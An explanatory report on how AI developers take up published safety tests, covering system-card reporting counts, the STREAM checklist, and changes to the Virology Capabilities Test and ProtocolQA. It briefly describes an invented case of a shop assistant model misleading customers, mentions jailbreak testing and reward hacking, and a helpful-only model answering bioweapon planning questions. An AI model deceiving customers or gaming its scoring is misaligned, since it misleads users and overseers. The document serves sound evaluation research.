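# How AI developers take up published safety tests and evaluation methods

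## What does it mean to adopt a method and not just a finding?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test them for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. University researchers, non-profit groups and government institutes also test these models, and many publish what they learn. A published study offers developers a finding, which is its conclusion, such as that models flatter their users. It also offers an evaluation method, which is everything someone else would need to produce such a finding again, from the test questions to the analysis of the answers. A developer can act on the finding without using the method, or run the method and do nothing about the results. It is often hard to tell from public documents which has happened.

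### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI testing, includes in its definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as its shared framework. By that definition, even a good question set is hardly a benchmark if one company keeps it to itself.

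People use "evaluation" to mean different things. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, uses the word for a single set of tasks. A footnote warns that other people call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. Evaluation practices are also unsettled. In January 2026 NIST, the United States standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

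The protocol is the set of rules for running an evaluation. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) sorts these rules into four groups: the tasks; the scoring rules and pass marks; the configuration of each run, such as the model version, prompts, tools and budget; and the analysis plan, which covers repeated trials, comparisons and uncertainty. Two teams that use the same questions but differ on the rest are running different tests. Any protocol also includes elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best or most revealing performance, for instance by rewording an instruction that the model misread. The Network's guide recommends that testers tune prompts on one set of questions and compute the final score on another, because tuning a prompt on the scored questions can inflate the model's score.

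Developers report their tests in a system card, also called a "model card" or "model report", which they publish with a new model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies that issue these cards. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that people choosing a model commonly rely on the results in the card and run no tests of their own.

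### An invented study

In an invented study, researchers give an AI model the role of a shop's online assistant. They write 200 scenarios in which a customer asks a question whose honest answer would lose the shop a sale, and they report that the model misleads the customer in 40 of them. Real safety tests often produce this kind of finding. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety tests, found that 79% rely mainly or only on the share of cases with one of two possible outcomes, such as safe or unsafe.

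The headline finding depends on a detailed method. Each scenario comes with a file of true facts about the products, and the prompts include an instruction to promote the shop's own brand. An answer counts as misleading if a customer who believed it would hold a false belief about anything in the file. Two people grade every answer separately, and a third settles their disagreements. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers run each scenario five times and count it if at least three of the five answers mislead. Human shop staff also answer the same 200 questions, and their score of 12 misleading answers is the human baseline.

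The 40 depends on each of these choices. If the researchers counted a scenario as soon as one answer in five misled, the same transcripts could give 70. If they removed the line about the shop's brand, the number might fall sharply, which would suggest that the test had measured obedience to the shop more than a general tendency to mislead. Without the 12, nobody could say whether 40 is bad in a trade where people are not always truthful either. Because of sampling error, 40 is also compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 26%, if the 200 scenarios are a random draw from all such situations.

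### Six grades of adoption

A company that reads the invented study could cite the finding, change its training or policy because of it, run the published test set, run the full protocol, adapt the protocol to its own product, or block a release because of the result. These grades are meant to help interpret the evidence and are not an established scale.

A company can cite a finding in one sentence, for example by writing in its system card that research has found misleading answers in shopping assistants and that it takes the problem seriously. An outsider sees only the reference. Reuel and colleagues scored developers' reports for detail from 0 to 3, and they gave a vague mention like this a 1.

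Changing training or policy takes more work and can be harder for outsiders to detect. The company might add training examples in which the assistant admits that a cheaper product would do, or it might forbid shops from instructing it not to. A new rule for shops appears in a dated public text, but outsiders can't see new training data unless the company describes them. If they later notice that the assistant has become more honest, the improvement may have other causes.

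The company begins to use the method when it runs the published test set on its own model. It reports 11 misleading answers across the 200 scenarios. However, it may have run each scenario only once, dropped the line about the shop's brand and used a second AI model as the grader. The card gives the name of the test and a score, and Reuel and colleagues would give this a 2. A reader cannot tell from the card whether 11 is a better result than 40 or comes from an easier test.

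Running the full protocol of the invented test means five runs per scenario, the original prompts, the same scoring rule and a comparison with the shop staff. To check that a company did this, an outsider needs a description complete enough to repeat the test, and access to the scenarios and the model. Health researchers have long distinguished adoption from fidelity. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) defines adoption as the intention, decision or action to use something new, and fidelity as the degree to which people carry it out as its designers prescribed. For AI tests, adoption is narrower because the company must use the method in its own testing, but a company can still adopt the test and run it with low fidelity. Where a card leaves out the number of runs or the prompts, *Agentic Artifact Creation* advises recording a gap in the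 evidence rather than guessing at the missing detail.

A company may have good reason to change the original test. If its assistant sells insurance by telephone, for example, questions about kitchen appliances tell the company little, so it might write new scenarios from its own customers' calls and keep the scoring rule. This is roughly consistent with the Network's guide, which recommends keeping the scoring the same across the models being compared but allows testers to vary how they prompt a model to suit the purpose of the test. An outsider would look for a list of the changes and the reason for each. OpenAI gave a description of this general kind in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company took anonymised user conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. Readers can follow the procedure, but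 they would need the conversations to repeat it. The method came from OpenAI's own published research, so this example shows how a company can adapt a method to its product but isn't evidence of whether companies adopt outsiders' work.

At the last grade, the test result can stop a release. For example, the company commits before testing to hold back any model that misleads in more than 20 of the 200 scenarios, then delays the new model because it misleads in 31. The best public evidence would be a threshold dated before the result, followed by a delay that the company attributes to the score. A passing score is almost no evidence, because the company would release the model with or without a binding threshold. A company could also reach this grade without reaching the others. It could let a crude in-house test stop a release while running the full published protocol only for the system card.

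Policy researchers have also graded the use of research. *Knowledge in process?* (de Goede, Putters and colleagues, 2010) describes a "ladder of research utilization" from 1980, whose seven steps lead from receiving results, through reading them and changing one's mind, to a successful policy. The ladder tracks the use of findings. A town council could reach the top by using one health survey without ever learning how to conduct a survey, so the ladder cannot distinguish adopting a method from adopting a finding. de Goede and colleagues also describe symbolic use, in which people invoke research to justify a position they hold for unrelated reasons, and note that it does not seem to fit anywhere on the ladder. Symbolic use has no fixed place among the six grades either, because a company could run the invented test exactly as designed for the sake of its reputation.

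### Two errors in reading public documents

A company may run a safety test and keep the result to itself, so the test's absence from a system card is not proof that the company skips it. When OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results, in May 2025, it called the contents only a "snapshot", according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. One employee of a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies avoid looking bad on environmental impact, "so they just don't report anything". The remark concerns energy and emissions, but a company with an embarrassing safety score would have the same motive for silence. A more respectable motive is to keep test questions out of later models' training data.

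There is even less evidence that companies privately run the tests they do not report. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks in universities and companies. Those in industry said that internal testing drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), but not on published benchmarks. The five were recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and social media, and so small a sample cannot represent the large developers. Even people who make published tests often do not know whether developers use them. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but still did not know whether any developer had used it. When a developer does not report a test, it is therefore best to treat its use of that test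 as unknown.

The second, opposite error is to assume that a test influenced a decision because a system card names it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 contains results from the company's standard test of requests for forbidden content, but OpenAI writes there that recent models perform almost perfectly on this test and that it no longer gives a useful signal of incremental change. A sudden fall in the score would presumably still raise an alarm, but the test could hardly have helped anyone choose between two good versions of the model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that it uses its published tests "as one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment". OpenAI thus claims that the tests have some influence but doesn't say how much. A company could show more by publishing what it changed after a bad score and how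 the model scored afterwards.

### When a finding is enough

A company can learn from a test without running it. If the invented study shows that most of the misleading answers come from the line about the shop's brand, the company can delete that line right away. The reason for the change is clear, and repeating the whole study with human shop staff would cost far more than making it. The published scenarios may also no longer be valid. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that a test prompt is valid only until someone shares it, because models soon learn published prompts and stop failing on them. A company that agrees would do better to write new scenarios.

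When nobody can predict what the remedy will do, it is hard to tell whether it worked. Suppose that the company trains its model on examples of honest sales talk, then tries 20 scenarios of its own and finds 2 misleading answers. The rate seems to have halved, from 20% to 10%. But a model that still misled in 20% of such situations would produce 2 or fewer misleading answers out of 20 about one time in five by chance. The new scenarios may also be easier than the old ones, or the graders more lenient. Or training may have led the assistant to leave out the cheaper product instead of stating falsehoods, which a loosely written scoring rule would miss. Customer complaints would not make up for these weaknesses in the test, because customers who believe a misleading answer seldom have reason to complain.

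To learn whether the training worked, the company has to test the model before and after it, using the same scoring rule and enough scenarios kept out of the training data. The scenarios can come from the paper or from the company. With 200 of them, a fall from 40 misleading answers to 20 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

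## How many published safety tests appear in developers' reports?

Developers' reports include results from few published safety tests. The most direct count covers seven well-known models released in 2025 and nine published safety tests. Of the 63 possible results, the developers reported 5. They reported 36 of 63 for nine tests of general ability. Other counts measure different things, but most also show little public reporting on safety. None of them can show how much testing companies do without publishing it.

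### The AI Index table

The count of 5 in 63 comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The report selects nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, a label that covers fairness, security and truthfulness as well as safety in the narrow sense, and marks each one for which a developer had reported a result. The nine include BBQ, which tests for social bias in a model's answers; StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules); WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons; and MakeMePay, in which one model tries to persuade another to hand over money. A matching table covers nine capability benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and similar subjects.

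| Model | Developer | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

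Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks. GPT-5.2 has one result, on StrongREJECT, which no other developer in the table reported.

The gap is wide, but the two lists are not fully comparable. The capability list treats three versions of MMLU, a general knowledge test, as one row, so a developer gets a tick for reporting any of them. It also consists of tests that Stanford HAI describes as the shared standard for reporting capability, and a list of less popular capability tests would have had more blanks. The table is not purely a measure of whether companies take up outsiders' work, because MakeMePay comes from OpenAI's own public collection of tests.

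The column for Grok 4.1 is empty, but xAI evidently published something about safety. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the public documents for five leading models and found that those for Grok 4.1 concentrate on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk (the risk from knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses). Either xAI's tests were not among the nine or the AI Index missed them. The table has so few ticks that adding four results for one model would raise the total from 8% to 14%, though that would still be far below 57%.

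### How many tests there are to choose from

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, including 57 from 2023. The AI Index lists only nine, so a developer could report several others from the catalogue and still have an empty column in the Index.

Many of the 195 would be awkward to use, however. Solanke classes 137 of the code repositories and 96 of the datasets as stale. A stale repository may still work, since a fixed list of questions may need no updates, but a company that finds a bug in the scoring code may have nobody to ask. The catalogue also lists 165 benchmarks that test models only in English, which limits their value for products sold worldwide. Only 7 of the 195 reach the "Popular" tier, which is for benchmarks that are community standards or have many citations, whether or not companies run them.

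Inconsistent score names also make it harder to count the published tests in developers' reports. Solanke found that benchmarks use the same label for different measurements. One benchmark's "refusal rate" is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down, so a higher number is better, while another's "over-refusal rate" is the share of harmless requests turned down, so a lower number is better. Some benchmarks calculate "attack success rate" by counting every successful jailbreak, while others count each type of attack once or grade the harm in the answer. If a system card gives an attack success rate of 3% without naming the test, a reader cannot tell whether the company used a published method, and a count of named benchmarks will omit the result.

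The catalogue has one author and has not been peer reviewed. Solanke also concedes that the evidence of inconsistent scores consists of examples, and that a full count of repeated labels would strengthen it.

### How much detail developers give

A tick in the AI Index shows that a result exists, even if the company explains it badly. Reuel and colleagues instead measured how detailed the reporting was. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 183 later sources, such as research papers and public rankings. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from outsiders, 13 came entirely from developers, and in 18 a developer compared its own model with other companies' models.

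The team scored each report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. On their scale, 0 means the report doesn't address the subject, and 3 means it describes an evaluation fully enough for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. Developers' reporting averaged 0.72 and outside reporting 2.62. The gap also appeared in a statistical model that allowed for the year and type of developer. On bias, the odds of a higher score were about one-fortieth as large for developers' reports as for outside reports.

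Part of this gap comes from how the team gathered the material. They found outside papers by searching for each of the seven subjects, so a paper in the sample was almost certain to contain an evaluation. A developer's release report was included whatever it contained, and it scored 0 on every subject it left out. The comparison still shows that a reader who wants a detailed evaluation of bias or harmful content will usually have to look outside the developer's own report, but it does not show that a typical outside researcher is three or four times as thorough as a typical company.

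Reuel and colleagues also report that developers' disclosure has declined over time. Weighting their quarterly averages by the number of models gives the following yearly scores for release reports:

| Year | Release reports | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.59 | 0.73 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
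| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The overall score fell by more than a third, but environmental reporting accounts for over half of the fall. Reporting on sensitive content, the subject closest to ordinary safety testing, hardly changed until 2025 and then fell slightly. The change in bias reporting was between these two, and its score for the last quarter, 1.09, was the highest since early 2023, though only 11 models came out in that quarter. The mix of developers also changed from year to year, so individual companies show the decline more clearly. Meta's reports scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then 1 for Llama 3 and again for Llama 4 in April 2025.

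These scores are an imperfect measure of the adoption of published tests. A company that invented its own bias test and described it thoroughly would earn a 3, while one that ran a well-known benchmark and gave only the score would earn a 2. The seven subjects also leave out biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, which account for much of the largest developers' safety testing. This helps explain why Anthropic, which leads the AI Index table, averages only 0.51 here, below Google at 1.17 and OpenAI at 0.74. Anthropic scored 0 on environmental impact and labour, which are unrelated to jailbreaks.

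*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures company disclosure more broadly. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score was 40.69, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba fell in between, with an average of 36.

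The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret. The set of companies changed, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the official project page at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, says that the researchers "raise the bar" for several questions. A company could therefore have lost points without publishing less. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

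In the index, Wan and colleagues found that companies ran a wide range of evaluations on their main models, but often explained little about the methods and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, a reader cannot rule out contamination, in which a model does well because the questions were in its training data.

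A single transparency score can also mislead, because it depends heavily on what is counted. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, whereas the Transparency Index gave it 14. They put 45% of the weight on safety evaluation and critical risks, while the index devotes about a third of its questions to data, computing power and other inputs to training. The two projects also scored different sets of models. The 80% is much weaker evidence than a score that researchers checked by hand, because it came from three language models voting on whether web search results covered each subject, at a cost of under three dollars for 50 models. Still, a company can publish a lot about safety and very little about everything else.

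### Who publishes safety results

Outsiders publish most of the results on safety benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project by an overlapping team, combined results from public rankings, testing software and contributors into one database of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Results that came from the developer alone made up 0.8% of those for safety benchmarks, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

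The 0.8% figure might mean that developers leave safety benchmarks to others, but it might also reflect how the database grew. An outside group that runs one safety test on 300 models adds 300 results, while a developer that reports the same test for its new model adds one. The database also includes thousands of models whose makers have never published a system card. The figure therefore describes the public record as a whole and is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google behaves.

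The database is more informative about whether results are checked by others. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. For the 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details and developers none. Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time.

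### Newer system cards

The newest models in the AI Index table are from the end of 2025, and the Transparency Index assessed older ones. It scored Anthropic on Claude 4, OpenAI on o3, Google on Gemini 2.5, Meta on Llama 4 and xAI on Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Developers have since released several generations of models.

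*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well benchmarks represent work inside organisations, gives a more recent count. It covers 267 launch posts, system cards and technical reports for the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, from January 2023 to October 2026. The researchers found 166 benchmarks that at least two of the five companies had reported, which shows that companies readily use benchmarks that their rivals also use. But they do not list the 166 or say how many concern safety. Capability tests probably make up most of them, because the study left out internal tests with no public description and launch posts tend to advertise what a model can do. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers. That interest is more relevant to their argument for new kinds of benchmark than to this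 count.

A count of benchmarks understates how much companies write about safety, because much of the safety testing described in their 2025 documents has no row in the AI Index table. Mamirov and colleagues found the most extensive safety sections in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5. These covered biological risk, hacking, deception and flattery, and included red-teaming by several outside organisations. Anthropic's documents for Claude 4.5 were the most detailed, with sections on risks from models that act on their own, on reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how it is scored) and on attempts to read a model's internal workings. Google's documents for Gemini 3 had sections on safety evaluations and on severe risks from advanced models. Meta's documents for Llama 4 covered safeguards, critical risks and the company's environmental footprint.

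None of these works gives a separate figure for safety tests in the system cards of models released in 2026, so the 8% should be read as a figure for 2025. The share in current cards could be higher or lower.

### Have developers moved to better private tests?

Companies could object that these counts miss the better tests they have developed to replace published ones. A private test can fit the company's product, and its questions are less likely to end up in training data. Stanford HAI accepts part of this argument. It notes that leading developers run internal evaluations, red-teaming and alignment tests (checks on whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended), but rarely disclose results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. The safety sections for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 are also long, so it is implausible that an almost empty row in the table means almost no testing.

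A company may run a test without reporting it, so a blank cell does not show that the test wasn't run. But the counts are relevant to whether companies have "moved", which implies that they once used the published tests. The AI Index found the same gap between capability and safety reporting in its 2024 and 2025 editions, and most of its nine benchmarks date only from 2024. The series gives no sign of an earlier period when developers commonly reported these tests and then gave them up. Meta's reporting on bias is a better candidate for such a change, since it was once detailed and later became vague. Meta may have replaced its earlier bias tests with better private ones, but its report on Llama 4 did not describe any. Reuel and colleagues give a score of 1 for a mention without details.

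The same scoring bears on whether the private tests are better, because it did not penalise a company for using its own test. Developers could have switched entirely to in-house methods and still averaged close to 3 by describing them well. Their average of 0.72 means that, on these seven subjects, they usually described neither published nor private tests in much detail. The study left out biological weapons and hacking, so this argument does not extend to them. Companies may have a sound reason to withhold detail on those subjects, because a precise description of a weapons test could help someone do harm.

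The capability results also count against the objection. Published capability tests leak into training data too, and companies also have private versions of them. Yet the developers in the AI Index reported 57% of the possible capability results. If leaks were the main reason to abandon published tests, capability reporting should be similarly low. Safety benchmarks may be worse than capability benchmarks. Stanford HAI points out that fairness depends heavily on context, so a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital. But it adds that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks are easier to test uniformly, and developers differ widely in whether and how they report those too. Developers may also report capability scores more often because high ones help sell a model, whereas safety scores can embarrass them. The counts don't show which explanation is right, and each may be true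 of some tests.

A company that believes its private test is better than a published one could support the claim without releasing the questions. It could run both tests on the same series of models, publish both sets of scores, and describe the kinds of failure that only the private test detected.

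## Do developers run published tests the way their authors designed them?

Developers often change published tests before running them, and their reports rarely give enough detail to identify every change. Some changes make a test harder or more realistic, but others hide a model's progress or produce scores that can't be compared with other companies' scores.

### What can change

The most detailed record of such changes concerns a capability test, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of the test, describes how companies ran it from one release to the next. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it tools for planning, running commands and editing files. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks and dropped the planning tool. It averaged five runs for Claude Opus 4.5,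 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks from o3-mini onwards, while Google seems to have used all 500.

Leaving out a few tasks can matter when companies compete over a few percentage points. A model that solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 tasks scores 80%. On all 500, it would score between 76% and 81%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Extra runs affect a score differently depending on how testers combine them. Averaging 25 runs instead of five makes a score steadier without raising or lowering it, so this change is an improvement. Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds raises the score. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* scores hacking challenges this way, with twelve attempts at each. That is reasonable for a test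 about attackers, who can keep trying, but the result is not comparable to a score from single attempts.

Tools can also change what a test measures. A model that can browse the internet may find the answers to a published test without working them out, so OpenAI left browsing results out of some of its charts. But a person trying to misuse the model would probably have internet access too. Browsing raised o3's score by 7% even on unpublished biology questions, whose answers were not online.

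Choosing which version of a model to test is part of elicitation. OpenAI asked its models long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The versions it planned to release refused every question about operational planning. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to comply even with unsafe requests, scored above 20% in every category. Testing only the release versions would have shown how well the refusals worked, but very little about the model's knowledge of the subject.

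### The STREAM reporting standard

Readers can judge such choices only if developers report them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
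|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat that the test concerns; which scores would cause or relieve concern; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, how graders worked |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, the methods used to bring out its best performance |
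| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, the uncertainty, the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored and who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, and what results would have overturned it |

A company earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a whole point for meeting its fuller requirement. On answer format, for example, a company meets the minimum by reporting that the questions were multiple choice. If an outside group designed the test and the company changed the recommended scoring or procedure, the company must also acknowledge the change and briefly justify it to earn full credit. A company that tests only some of the questions should likewise give the size of the original set and explain how it chose the ones it used.

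The standard covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues write that a report can comply even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as readers have the information to find the flaws. A company can therefore change a test in any way and still comply fully if it reports the changes. Facts that appear only elsewhere, such as a human baseline in the original paper, don't count, because the standard applies to a single document. Instead of publishing details that could help someone build a weapon, the company can show them to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation.

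### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison measures ordinary practice, not compliance. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

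For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. (The total is 23 apparently because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.) The figure of 16 is flattering because it combines the best treatment of each criterion from any test in any report, and no single test came close to it. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

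No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: a sample question from the test, a full description of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have led the company to a different conclusion about risk. The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic described a set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", but without an example a reader cannot tell whether the questions require simple facts or a long plan.

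OpenAI's safety policy mentions "indicative thresholds" that the company uses internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. But Reed and colleagues found no explanation of how a different set of results would have combined into a different verdict.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and its history shows how much the answer format can matter. The test comes from SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. The team reduced these to 322 through expert review and by discarding questions that non-experts could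 answer with a web search.

SecureBio recommends the multiple-response form of the test, in which the model must select every correct option and no incorrect one. OpenAI used the single-answer form, in which the model must pick one correct option, on an early set of 350 questions. Both o1 and its successor o3 scored 59%. Reed and colleagues report that o3 did clearly better than o1 in SecureBio's later tests with the recommended form.

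| Form of the test | Questions | o1 | o3 | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 350 | 59% | 59% | 0 points | 3.7 points |
| Multiple response | 322 | 35% | 44% | 9 points | 3.8 points |

The standard errors in the last column show how much the gain could vary by chance. They come from the textbook formula for the difference between two scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions, √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]. The formula assumes that the questions are drawn at random from all questions of this kind, that each model answers each question once, and that the two models' errors are independent. On these assumptions, the single-answer result is compatible with a true gain of up to about 7 points. In the multiple-response form, if the models were equally good, a difference of 9 points or more would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

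The last assumption is almost certainly false, because both models answered the same questions and probably failed many of the same ones. That makes the true standard errors smaller. If the correlation between the two models' results were 0.5, the 3.7 would fall to 2.6.

The easier, single-answer format could hide a gain because a model can answer correctly by recognising the right option or ruling out the others, even if it is unsure about some of them. In the multiple-response form, a mistake about any option makes the whole answer wrong. For example, if every question had five options and a model judged each one independently, a model that was right about 81% of the options would answer 35% of the questions correctly, and one that was right about 85% would answer 44% correctly. An improvement of 4 points on each option would thus become a gain of 9 points on the test. If the single-answer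 score rose by only about 4 points, a test with 350 questions could easily fail to detect the gain.

Reed and colleagues suggest another possibility, that scores on the single-answer form had little room left to rise. Scores on the harder form did have room. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the 322 questions when SecureBio tested it in April 2026.

These figures do not prove that the format caused the whole difference. The gains of 0 and 9 points are only about 1.7 standard errors apart if all the results are independent. The question sets also differed slightly, and different organisations ran the tests. To isolate the effect of the format, one tester would have to give both models the same questions in both formats.

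Published error margins can be too small for this kind of comparison. OpenAI says its confidence intervals can be too narrow because they include variation between a model's attempts at the same question but not all the variation between questions. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, over at least ten runs. That margin seems to have the same limitation, since the choice of 322 questions alone could add a standard error of up to 2.8 points.

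OpenAI published its system card on 16 April 2025, before SecureBio published the recommended method, so it can't fairly be accused of ignoring the designers' instructions. OpenAI stated which form of the test it had used but did not explain that this form might hide progress. Anthropic used the multiple-response form in its report, published in May. Google still used the single-answer form in its report dated 27 June, though it may have run the test much earlier.

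### Human baselines

A human baseline is useful only if people and models took the same test. OpenAI compared its models' scores on the single-answer form with a human average of 40%, which even GPT-4o, an older model, exceeded. SecureBio's experts averaged 22.1% on the multiple-response form, even though SecureBio had matched the questions to each expert's specialities. Comparing o3's 59% on the single-answer form with the experts' 22.1% would greatly overstate o3's lead.

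Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on biological and chemical benchmarks only with those of earlier Gemini models. It gave no human scores, so readers could not tell how the model compared with a specialist. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. However, they note that the experts took the harder form of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one, so the comparison on that test makes the model look better than it should.

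Google did better than OpenAI and Anthropic in one respect, as only Google printed labelled confidence intervals for its virology score.

### ProtocolQA

OpenAI handled another published test, ProtocolQA, much more openly. FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for biology, made the test by inserting errors into published laboratory protocols. Each question describes a faulty procedure and its result, and the test-taker chooses a fix from several options. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions to require a short written answer, and said this made the test harder and more realistic.

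The new format made the old human scores unusable, so OpenAI gave the new version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score 54%. Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the consensus score, and only the helpful-only version of o3 with internet access reached the median. OpenAI also warned that online discussion of the original questions might have contaminated the test.

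OpenAI's switch from multiple choice to written answers is a good example of how to change a published test, because a model can no longer guess from a list of options and the human comparison is still valid. However, Anthropic and Google reported results on the multiple-choice version, so their scores are not comparable with OpenAI's. Written answers are also not always harder than multiple choice. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that models scored higher on the virology test with written answers than with the multiple-response form.

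### Have later system cards followed STREAM?

It is unclear whether system cards published since STREAM came out in August 2025 follow the standard. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes STREAM as a proposal by GovAI researchers and others, and names no company that uses it. GovAI, a research group where two of the standard's eight authors work, would have had reason to mention an adopter. But a company could follow the checklist without citing it, since many of its items are ordinary good practice.

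Developers have continued to use the tests. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* has sections on both the virology test and the written version of ProtocolQA. Someone would have to grade cards like this one against the same criteria to find out whether the reporting has improved. Reed and colleagues recommended repeating their comparison for newer models, and in 2025 they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

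The trend differed between companies. Ho and Berg noted that Anthropic's discussion of biological tests grew from several paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4. But OpenAI's section for o3 appeared substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini.

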